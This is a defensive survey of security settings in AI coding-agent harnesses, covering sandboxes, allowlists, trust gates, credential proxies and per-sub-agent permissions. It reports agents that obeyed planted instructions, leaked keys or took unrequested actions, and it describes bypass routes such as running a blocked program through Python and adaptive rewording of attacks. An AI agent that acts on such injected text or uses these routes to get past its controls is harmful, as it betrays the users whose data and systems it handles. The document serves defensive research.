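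Zhu and colleagues tested six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. They chose harnesses in which at most one of the ten mechanisms was absent or unresolved, so these six have more security settings than most. All six used the model GLM-5.2. The researchers ran each combination of task, harness and setting ten times, each time in a new container, for a total of 2,500 trials.

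### Results with each setting on and off

In the table, attack success is the share of attack checks that came out positive, and utility is the share of useful-work checks that the agent passed. Each row includes only the harnesses that ran with the setting both on and off.

| Setting | Harnesses | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Utility, off | Utility, on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
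| Automatic approval | 6 | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Path limits | 4 | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| MCP permissions | 6 | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Project trust | 5 | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
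| Injection filtering | 1 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

The rows do not show which setting is best, because each setting was tested with different tasks and attacks. The injection filter's result was two fewer positive checks out of 60 in a single harness, which could easily be chance. The filter looks for explicit injection patterns, but many of the planted instructions read like ordinary project procedures.

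### Who reviews the requests

Automatic approval made the largest difference, raising attack success by 66.4 percentage points. But when it was off, a second language model reviewed the requests instead of a person, so the 29.2% attack success rate depends partly on that model's judgement.

The same reviewer also produced very different results in different harnesses. With review, attacks on Gemini CLI succeeded only 3.3% of the time, and the agent still passed 94.6% of the checks on useful work. No attacks on Qwen Code succeeded, but it passed only half of these checks. Attacks on Codex CLI succeeded 81.7% of the time even with review. A likely reason is that the harnesses send different operations for approval, and the reviewer can block only the operations it receives.

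Human reviewers might do worse. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. The paper also points out that even a careful reviewer may not be able to tell what a command will do from its text, as with the `npm run build` command that Ana approved.

Caper runs each command in a container with no network access and gives a reviewing model a short report of what the command did. If the reviewing model rejects the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. On tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a project's tools, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. The agent's model was the same throughout, so the difference came from the approval system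 and the harness around it. Caper can't undo an email or a payment, so it is less useful for agents that act on outside services.

### Why restrictions block honest work

Network isolation stopped almost every attack, but it also reduced utility by 24.5 points. In one task, the agent had to repair a project's list of dependencies and install them from a package registry. One package contained a script that sent data to the attacker during installation. Blocking the network cut the attack success rate against Claude Code from 100% to zero, but its utility also fell from 96% to 76% because it could not download the packages. Across all the network tasks, 161 of the 162 additional failed checks required a connection, and results for checks on local code barely changed.

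How much a restriction reduces utility therefore depends on the task, as read-only mode also shows. Its utility loss of 34 points came almost entirely from one of its two tasks, which required changes to a takeaway ordering program. Utility fell from 82% to 25% on that task, but only from 54% to 50% on the other, an audit of bike dispatch records. Despite its large average loss, read-only mode would suit someone who wants an agent to review code without changing it.

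Project trust reduced utility only in Gemini CLI, which refused to start in an untrusted project and so failed every check in all 40 trials. The other four harnesses kept 100% utility, and the attack success rate against them fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

A security restriction can also improve an agent's task results. Some agents followed a planted instruction to copy a signing key into a report, and the copied key made the report fail its utility checks. The command denylist blocked the copying, and more reports passed.

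*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader estimate of the drawbacks of security restrictions, though it did not measure attacks. It tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 programming tasks. The strictest policy removed administrator rights, made system folders read-only and allowed connections to only 205 domains. It reduced success by 7.1 to 18.3 points and raised the average cost per task by 16% to 167%.

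The policy made seven of the tasks impossible. On the other 82, agents rarely gave up early. More of them ran out of time or produced a wrong solution, often after trying to rebuild something the policy had blocked. Davidovich and colleagues could largely predict these failures by running each task's reference solution under the policy. Success fell by 15.8 points on tasks whose reference solution no longer worked and by only 2 points on the rest. A company could run the same check on its own tasks before tightening its settings.

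An obvious compromise is to allow only the connections that the work needs. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested this with a small set of tasks and one local model:

| Configuration | Attack runs with harm | Honest runs completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No restrictions | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox with no network | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Sandbox, plus a program outside it that sends approved requests | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
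| The same, plus a check for secrets in the request | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

In the third configuration, the program checked each request's destination but not its contents. A planted instruction could therefore make the agent add a secret to a report it was allowed to send. The final check looked for complete lines from files that held secrets, so it missed two cases in which the agent sent a secret value without the label that came before it in the file.

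### Routes that stay open

Command allowlists reduced utility only slightly, but half of the checks for attack effects were still positive. In one Qwen Code trial, the harness blocked an unauthorised checking program, but the agent then ran it through Python, which was on the allowlist. The agent passed all six utility checks, and all three attack effects occurred. In another trial, the agent completed the same task without running the program, so the task didn't require it.

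An allowlist that includes Python permits nearly anything a Python program can do. Developers can't simply remove Python from the list, because many coding tasks require it. The allowlist reduced attack success from 93% to 18% in the Qwen Code harness, but only from 100% to 95% in the gptme harness.

The effect of path limits varied even more. They reduced attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme, but attack success stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code and fell only from 92.5% to 90% in Qwen Code. Attack success with path limits on averaged 46.9% across these four systems, but none of them had a rate near that average. Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot have path limits that users can't switch off, and attack success was still at least 90% in both.

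The attacks on path limits used helper programs that wrote or deleted files outside the permitted folders. Codex CLI's sandbox restricts every program started from its shell tool. A rule that covers only the agent's own file-editing tool would not stop a helper program, which may explain the difference. A user who sees "path limits: on" in a settings menu can't tell which kind of limit the harness has.

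In the MCP tests, permissions helped much more when the attack needed a tool that the legitimate task didn't. In the two tasks where it did, permissions reduced attack success from 83% to 8%. In the third task, false business records led the agent to delete evidence and change policies through operations that the permissions still allowed, and attack success fell only from 82% to 77%.

*Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) found a similar effect in a small pilot with one model. Attacks succeeded in 14.8% of runs with ordinary tool calls and in none when the agent had only about 2.4 tools, mainly because the tool the attacker needed was usually missing. But another model chose which tools to offer. When a malicious tool's description included an instruction to always select it, a model prompted to choose tools selected it in all 39 tasks.

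Some attacks still worked in untrusted projects too, almost all of them in two of the four tasks. In one, project instructions described disclosing a confidential ticket as routine. In the other, a release procedure included instructions for the agent to download and run outside code. Project trust controls what a harness loads automatically, but the agent may still read the same instructions when it opens the project's files.

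The denylist's near-perfect result is less impressive than it seems because all of the improvement came from one of its two tasks. In the other, no attacks worked even with the denylist off. Codex CLI and gptme have denylists that users can't switch off, yet attacks on the task that improved still succeeded 20% of the time in Codex CLI and 80% in gptme.

### One model, few tasks and fixed attacks

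Using one model makes the comparison between settings fair, but another model could give very different figures. *HarnessSafe* (2026) kept Claude Code fixed and changed only the model, and the overall safety score ranged from 22.7 to 58.7. If a model never follows the planted instructions, a restriction can't reduce attack success, but it may still block legitimate work. The test of read-only mode came close to this case, because only 8.3% of its attack checks were positive with the mode off.

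The harness also matters. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.4 in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex CLI. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* tested two related agents, both running Kimi-K2.5, and found that attacks that spread to other computers succeeded 8% of the time in OpenClaw and 67% of the time in KimiClaw. Which harness is safer can depend on the attack. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), Claude Code did better than GitHub's Copilot CLI against one attack and worse against a variant of it, with the same model in both.

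Ten trials of one task also provide less evidence than ten different tasks. Most mechanisms had only two tasks, so one unusual task could determine the result, as it did for the denylist. Zhu and colleagues also wrote their attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can revise an attack that fails. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the effect of such revision on seven agents that use a web browser. The original attacks succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise them over up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to between 31% and 95%.

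Rewording the attack would probably help an attacker less against network isolation, which blocks a connection regardless of what the model has read. It could help much more against a denylist or an allowlist, because the attacker could ask for a command that the list permits.

The rates also count checks instead of whole attacks. In the dependency task with the network open, Gemini CLI had 10 positive attack checks out of 20, from ten trials with two checks each. This could mean that both harmful effects occurred in half of the trials, or that one occurred in every trial, which a user might consider a 100% success rate for the attacker. Tasks with more checks carry more weight. In the automatic approval test, the job scheduler task provided five of every six attack checks, and a single task about settlement fees provided the sixth.

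### Permissions for each sub-agent

These settings all apply to the whole agent, so they must permit everything any part of the task requires. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) built a narrower arrangement, CapScope, on Pi and tested it in *Authority Is Not a String*.

Suppose Ana asks an agent to repair a failing program. An orchestrator assigns one sub-agent to run the tests, one to edit the code and one to check the repair. The test output contains a planted instruction to replace a signing key in the source code. If all three sub-agents share one policy, it must allow source edits for the repair, so the sub-agent that runs the tests could replace the key. Under CapScope, that sub-agent can read files and run tests but can't edit anything.

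CapScope sets the permissions in three steps:

1. Before the agent reads any project files, a separate model call receives only Ana's request and the names of the files. It proposes the permissions that the whole task will need.
2. Ordinary code validates the proposal and fixes it as an upper limit.
3. When the orchestrator assigns work, it requests permissions for the sub-agent. The harness grants only those within the limit and checks them before every tool call.

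The harness keeps the permissions outside the prompt, so a planted instruction can't expand them. Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three alternatives on five small Python repairs with the model Qwen3.5-flash, running each arrangement 75 times.

| Permissions | Runs in which the attack took effect | Repairs completed | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
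| Fixed denylist | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| Policy written for the task, shared by all sub-agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The denylist stopped nearly every attack in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* but made almost no difference in the tests by Bouras and colleagues. They chose attacks that look like ordinary development work, such as editing a project file, and a general denylist can't forbid those actions without stopping the agent from doing its job.

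CapScope completed as many repairs as the shared policy and allowed far fewer attacks. The model still requested the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, so most of the protection came from the harness refusing those requests. All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file that the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues trace the remaining attacks to permissions wider than necessary, or to planted text that influenced how the orchestrator assigned work.

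Of the seven repairs that failed under CapScope, two lacked a permission they needed. In two more, the sub-agent running the tests proposed the right edit, but the orchestrator never passed the edit to the sub-agent that could make it. The other three ended with working code but exceeded the 15-minute limit. Restricted runs took more than twice as long as unrestricted ones, partly because the model often kept retrying an action that the harness had refused, with no user present to stop it.

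The results come from the system's own developers and cover only small repairs. A larger job, such as moving a project to a new library, would be harder to plan from a list of file names, so missing permissions might be more common. CapScope also doesn't keep files secret, because every sub-agent can use search commands such as `grep` to read files outside the permitted folders. Running a project's tests also runs the project's code, so a sandbox is still necessary to limit what that code can do.

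## Design choices that leave fewer paths to defend

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which includes eight principles for designing secure software. Three of them bear directly on how many paths an agent's developers have to defend:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object.
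- Least privilege: give each program and user only the privileges the job requires.

Their argument for small mechanisms applies well to agents. Testing the normal features won't reveal an unwanted access path, because nobody tries that path in ordinary use. The faulty `read_file` function, for example, worked correctly for `README.md`. Someone has to read the code line by line to find such a path, which is practical only if there is little code.

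Small mechanisms and least privilege can remove a path, while complete mediation guards the paths that remain. OpenClaw's developers used both approaches to break an attack chain that led to remote code execution. They removed the route for changing approval rules and added a check on gateway addresses. The check has to be correct for every address and stay correct as the program changes, while the removed route needs attention only if someone adds it back. Removing a route also takes away a function that somebody may have wanted. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) suggest in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* that anyone who needs to change approval rules remotely should have a separate protocol with stricter access.

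### Fewer tools, unless one is a shell

In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave an agent five tools: reading files, writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and starting a pipeline (an automated series of build or deployment steps). One task needed only the file tools, but the agent went beyond the task in 4 of 10 runs, typically by using the shell. When an allowlist restricted its tools, it stayed within the task in every run. The number of completed tasks fell from 7 to 6, which could easily be chance. The security improvement was almost guaranteed, since an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have, so the useful finding is how often the agent used a shell it didn't need.

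AgenTRIM, which Goel describes briefly, limits the agent's tools at each step to those the step requires, much as Prometheus does. Its developers also count a missing tool as a fault, because an agent can't finish its work without the right tool. Limiting tools by step closes the path from a stranger's text to any tool the current step lacks, but the path stays open if a single step has to both read the text and edit a file.

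An agent with a shell can still do most of what its removed tools allowed. Barbaste and colleagues advise developers to start with a shell as the only tool and add others when the agent fails without them. This is about the smallest set of tools possible, which fits Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism, but it conflicts with their principle of least privilege because the shell gives the agent every privilege of the account it runs under. Reducing tools therefore helps most in agents that don't need a shell, such as one that only manages a calendar.

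Other tools can be as broad as a shell even if they look narrower. A pipeline often runs with production credentials that the agent lacks, so an agent confined to a container may gain more power by starting one. In Goel's pipeline test, scripts leaked secrets in all ten runs. A policy check on the scripts prevented the leaks in all ten, but the agent still has the pipeline tool, so that path still has to be defended.

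### One sender check for fifteen messaging services

OpenClaw's fifteen messaging adapters each decided separately whether a sender could instruct the agent, and 13 of the February advisories came from adapters that trusted a name people can change. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13. In Python, a shared check might look like this:

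```python
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Sender:
    service: str         # "telegram"
    account_id: str      # permanent, set by the service
    display_name: str    # for people to read, never checked

def may_instruct(sender, allowlist):
    return (sender.service, sender.account_id) in allowlist
```

Each adapter turns an incoming message into a `Sender`, and only `may_instruct` checks the allowlist. The allowlist stores the service with each ID because account 12345 on Telegram and account 12345 on Discord may belong to different people.

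This design keeps all fifteen routes into the agent. It replaces fifteen access decisions with one, but each route's adapter must still translate messages into a common format, and it can do so incorrectly. An adapter that copied a Telegram username into `account_id` would bring back the original flaw, and one that copied in a WhatsApp group's ID would bring back a later flaw. Developers therefore also need tests that every adapter must pass. In one such test, the agent must refuse a message from a stranger's account with the display name `ana`.

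Signature checks are harder to share because each service signs its messages differently. Suwansathit and colleagues propose that each adapter supply its own verification code, which would have to pass a common set of tests. They believe these tests would have exposed a missing check in the adapter for Telnyx, a telephone service, and checks that the Telegram and Twilio adapters wrongly skipped.

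The case for shared checks is a judgement based on reading the repairs, since nobody has rebuilt the adapters this way and counted the flaws. In the February collection, 12 of the 35 adapter advisories concerned leaked credentials or injected content, which a sender check wouldn't address. Another 84 adapter advisories followed by April, and Suwansathit and colleagues did not analyse those as closely. Sharing the checks would also require rewriting the existing adapters, and one mistake in the shared function would affect every service at once.

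### Limits that hold whatever the command says

A shared check on commands is harder to get right, because the text of a command doesn't determine what it will do. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, July 2026), a review, cites a test of command denylists by a system called ShellSieve. ShellSieve uses a language model to propose ways around a denylist, then runs them in a sandbox to see whether they work. Of 1,709 denylists from GitHub, 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

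Developers can improve text checks. OpenClaw's check on `sort` used to allow options that were on neither the permitted list nor the forbidden one. The repaired check expands abbreviations and refuses any option that is unknown or ambiguous. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless it has a reason to allow it. Suwansathit and colleagues want the whole allowlist to work this way, with code that interprets each command as the shell would. The agent would still have to predict the shell's behaviour, though, and later bypasses of OpenClaw's checks exploited other gaps in its predictions.

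The operating system can refuse an action when a program attempts it, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. On Linux, Codex CLI starts commands through Bubblewrap, a program that gives a process a restricted view of the computer. Barbaste and colleagues report that the process has read-only access to the disk except for chosen folders, has no network access and can't see other processes. Codex also keeps the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders read-only inside a project the agent can otherwise edit. This prevents an agent following a planted instruction from using the shell to put a harmful command in `.git/config` for Git to run later.

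Some paths remain. A harmful setting that came with the project is still in `.git/config`. Commands can still read the read-only disk, so one could print Ana's private key into the prompt unless the user also hides the folder that holds it. The command couldn't upload the key, but a tool outside the sandbox might.

Barbaste and colleagues estimate that a built-in sandbox also takes several thousand lines of code, with a different mechanism for each of Linux, macOS and Windows. Gemini CLI needs less code because it relies on programs that the operating system already provides. The software that enforces a sandbox can also have flaws, such as CVE-2024-21626, a bug in the container program runc that let a container reach the host's files. Rashidi describes a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had deliberately left in containers.

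The evidence is stronger here than for shared checks. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, path limits stopped every attack in Codex CLI but almost none in Claude Code or Qwen Code.

OpenCode parses commands and asks for approval before running one that names a path outside the project. This approach falls between matching text and building a sandbox. By default, OpenCode allows almost everything inside the project, and in automated runs it refuses anything it would otherwise have asked about. This spares Ana many prompts and needs no special support from the operating system. But the check works only if the path appears in the command. If the agent writes a script that opens the key and then runs `python script.py`, the parser finds only a file inside the project. The check makes careless access less likely but still leaves a way to reach the key. Barbaste and colleagues based their account of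 it on reading the code and ran no attacks against it.

### Credentials in a separate process

An agent inherits access keys and permissions from its account. Security researchers call these ambient authority, because a program gets them from its surroundings without asking. Goel tested an agent with secrets in its environment, and it exposed them in all ten runs. After Goel removed the secrets, the agent exposed none and still completed every task, but took about 23 seconds longer. This removal added the least time of any in the experiment, but the tasks evidently didn't need the secrets, and many real tasks do.

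A proxy can let an agent use a credential without holding it. Codex CLI includes one, and so does Omnigent, a program from Databricks that runs other companies' harnesses. Barbaste and colleagues describe the design, which works roughly as follows:

1. The agent's process receives a placeholder instead of the real access token.
2. The agent sends a web request containing the placeholder to a proxy outside the sandbox.
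3. The proxy compares the destination with its rules and refuses any host they don't permit.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.

An attacker who controls the agent can't steal the token, because it never enters the sandbox, but can still have the agent use it. If Ana's token allows deleting repositories, a planted instruction could lead the agent to send a deletion request that the proxy forwards to a permitted host. Tokens with narrower rights limit the damage. For a company's agent, Goel recommends tokens that carry only the rights of the person making the request, so that employees can't use the agent to read files the company has withheld from them.

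The proxy has to decrypt the agent's web traffic to replace the placeholder, so it becomes a valuable target itself. But it is smaller than the harness and doesn't interpret strangers' text as instructions.

In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that processes input. A flaw in the input code could therefore let an attacker bypass or change the file check. If the check ran in a separate process under its own account, it would survive that flaw, but developers would then have to defend the connection between the two processes.

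### Project settings that wait for trust

Pi loads a project's extensions, skills, prompt templates and visual themes only after the user has trusted the folder. Until then, a stranger's project can't use those features to run code or add instructions.

Pi makes an exception for context files, the project notes that an agent reads at the start of a session. It loads them whether or not the user trusts the folder, so an injected instruction can reach the agent before the user has trusted anything. A folder also inherits the trust decision made for its nearest parent folder. If Ana trusts her downloads folder, a project she unpacks there next month is trusted too.

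A harness also has to wait for the user to trust a project before it runs the project's code or applies its settings. Rashidi used the US government's vulnerability database to confirm two Claude Code flaws that took effect before the user had made that decision. One ran a project's code before the user accepted the trust prompt (CVE-2025-59536, fixed in version 1.0.111). The other could send out data, including the user's Anthropic access key, while the project was loading (CVE-2026-21852, fixed in 2.0.65). A harness that reads no project settings until the user answers is less prone to such mistakes than one that reads them all and tries to block the dangerous ones.

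Trust gates roughly halved attack success in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Their main drawback is that honest projects' tools and settings don't work until the user agrees. After that, the gate offers no further protection.

### Small cores and other people's code

Pi's developers keep features such as sub-agents and sandboxing out of the core and let users add them as extensions. If a user doesn't install an extension, its code paths don't exist on their computer. Operating-system designers began trying the same idea in the 1970s and 1980s, and they call a very small privileged core a microkernel.

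Moving functions out of the core can shift the risk to third-party code. An extension in Pi can inspect a tool call, change its arguments or block it. This lets an extension add a permission check, but a malicious one could use the same ability to rewrite every command. Skills in OpenClaw had a similar problem. Suwansathit and colleagues found no signature or hash that would let the program detect a modified skill when installing it. Pirch and colleagues conclude that moving a function out of the core improves security only if the function loses privileges and the core controls what it can request.

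Their tests give some evidence on this. They ran 16 attacks on four agents and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The agents were OpenClaw, nanobot, IronClaw (a security-focused agent written in Rust) and NemoClaw (Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw in a container). The attacker could either send the agent messages or supply a skill. The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded against each agent.

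| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | nanobot | NemoClaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running injected or downloaded commands | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Other users' data, other skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent's own code, settings and secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Messages and web requests to outsiders | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
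| Logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Nanobot has a core loop of under 6,000 lines, and it resisted all five attacks on its own code, settings and secrets. But Pirch and colleagues had enabled its sandbox, which probably explains that result better than the size of the core. The small core did not stop a skill from downloading and running a program, or from reading another skill's private file.

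IronClaw comes closer to what Pirch and colleagues recommend. It runs tools in WebAssembly, a format that lets the harness control everything a program can reach, and gives them access only to a work folder and a list of web addresses. These restrictions don't apply to tools from MCP servers. IronClaw also did well partly because it lacks the features that four of the attacks needed. Leaving those features out improves security but limits what users can do.

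For agents that do accept outside code, Barbaste and colleagues recommend handling skills like any other software package. Hermes, for example, assigns each skill a trust level, scans it and can quarantine it. Its scan can miss new attacks, and Barbaste and colleagues did not measure how often it does.

### Sandboxes that are off by default

OpenClaw has a Docker sandbox, but it is off by default in version 2026.4.15, which Pirch and colleagues tested. That may be why Barbaste and colleagues list OpenClaw as having no sandbox. Nanobot's developers also leave its sandbox off by default, because it works only on Linux and they want the same defaults on every system.

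Pirch and colleagues kept OpenClaw's default settings because most people would, and all 16 attacks succeeded. They argue that users shouldn't need expert knowledge to be reasonably safe. This is again the principle of fail-safe defaults. It matters more for agents than for much other software because a user who leaves the sandbox off may notice nothing wrong for months.

Pirch and colleagues didn't repeat the test with OpenClaw's sandbox on, so it doesn't show how much the sandbox would have helped. The results also depended heavily on the model, which was an open-weight Qwen model in the main test. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the same wording, only 5 of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw succeeded, while 6 of the 12 on IronClaw still did. Many of the attacks on OpenClaw failed because GPT-5.5 declined to cooperate, which a reworded request might change, so these results are weak evidence that OpenClaw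 without its sandbox is about as safe as IronClaw, which was built for security. The researchers didn't have the budget to try many rewordings.

A sandbox that is on by default blocks some legitimate work, and a user who is blocked repeatedly may turn off every protection at once. Hermes limits the damage by blocking a short list of catastrophic commands even when the user has turned approvals off, though this leaves most other paths open. It also reads the approvals setting only at startup, so a malicious skill can't turn approvals off later.

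### Building agents like operating systems

Pirch and colleagues combine many of these choices in a proposal to secure agents the way operating systems secure computers. In their comparison, the model is an untrusted user and the harness is the kernel, the privileged core that controls what everything else may do. Tools correspond to system calls, skills to programs, and the prompt to memory.

A user's program can't normally replace the kernel's `read` call, but a skill can change the `PATH` variable, which sets where the computer looks for programs, so that a trusted command name starts the attacker's program. Pirch and colleagues want a fixed tool register that skills can't alter. They also want logs that an agent can add to but never edit, because an attacker could delete log entries in three of the four agents.

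Pirch and colleagues' most ambitious suggestion is to give each tool call only the data it requires, so a weather lookup would never share a context with Ana's email. Two programs on a computer can't read each other's memory and have to pass results through an explicit channel, but the tools in all four agents share one prompt. None of the four agents implements the suggestion, so its overhead is unknown, and some tasks require mixing sources, such as answering email by consulting a calendar.

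The operating-system analogy breaks down because a permitted tool call may not do what the person meant. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, point out that a system call has a fixed format and known effects, while a model chooses a tool call by interpreting ordinary language. In their example, someone asks an agent to clean up old records, and it calls a deletion tool with a wildcard that removes far more than the person intended. A kernel would allow the call because the tool exists, the agent has permission to use it and the arguments are valid.

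An attacker can exploit the same gap. If Ana's agent may send messages, a planted instruction can make it send her notes to a stranger, and the permission check will still pass. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested contacted outsiders when an attacker asked. Agents can also take unrequested actions without an attacker. Rashidi cites an experiment in which Claude Code did so in 17.1% of runs after the researchers deleted a sentence stating what it was allowed to do, compared with 0% when the sentence was in place.

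Steinder and Franke propose that the platform sort operations by whether they can be undone, and require additional authorisation for those that can't. Reading a file changes nothing, a company can cancel a mistaken order, and nobody can unsend an email. This would reduce the harm from a permitted call without requiring the platform to recognise an attacker's purpose. However, somebody would have to classify every tool, and an assistant that sends forty emails a day would need approval forty times. Steinder and Franke have built parts of their wider design in an open-source prototype, rossoctl, but report no attack tests.

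A harness can also record where each instruction came from. OpenClaw now marks each message as coming from an outside user, another session or the system itself. The harness could use these labels to refuse a deletion that began with an outside user's message. OpenClaw mainly uses them to keep messages from other sessions out of the agent's long-term memory and to add a prompt note, which the model may ignore. Labels also become unreliable once the model combines text from several sources into one request.

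### Defences that researchers have tested together

Most of these choices are compatible, and a careful developer might combine a sandbox, a credential proxy and per-step permissions in one agent. Rashidi looked for evidence on such combinations in 39 papers on the security of running agents and found very little. Five of the papers propose ways to isolate an agent and six propose access controls, but none of these eleven compares the two kinds of method on a shared benchmark.

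The published results are hard to compare because each group chose its own attacks. Open Agent Passport, an access-control system, cut attack success from 74.6% to zero under a strict policy. IsolateGPT, which separates an agent's apps from one another, blocked several kinds of attack and slowed most requests by less than 30%. A developer can't tell from these results which system would stop more attacks or whether using both would add protection. Rashidi also found that none of the eleven papers tried the bypasses that ShellSieve had used against real denylists. All the access controls depend on a correct policy, and those denylists suggest that it is optimistic to expect one.

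The review has its own limits, because Rashidi worked alone, did not search exhaustively and placed each paper in a single category, although some combine several methods. The pattern also has small exceptions. Singh and Srinivasa added defences to one agent in stages, and their check for secrets stopped some of the harm that a sandbox and a destination filter had let through. Zhu and colleagues' much larger experiment changed one setting at a time, so it can't show how settings combine.

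A direct test of whether a second defence helps would run the same attacks with no defence, with a sandbox alone, with access controls alone, and with both. Suppose the sandbox alone lets 20% of attacks through and the access controls alone let 30% through. If the two fail independently, only 6% would get past both. If every attack that defeats the sandbox also defeats the access controls, 20% would still get through, and the access controls would add no protection. The true share getting past both is probably above 6%, because some attacks defeat both for the same reason. For example, neither defence blocks an email that the agent is allowed to send to an address it is allowed to contact.
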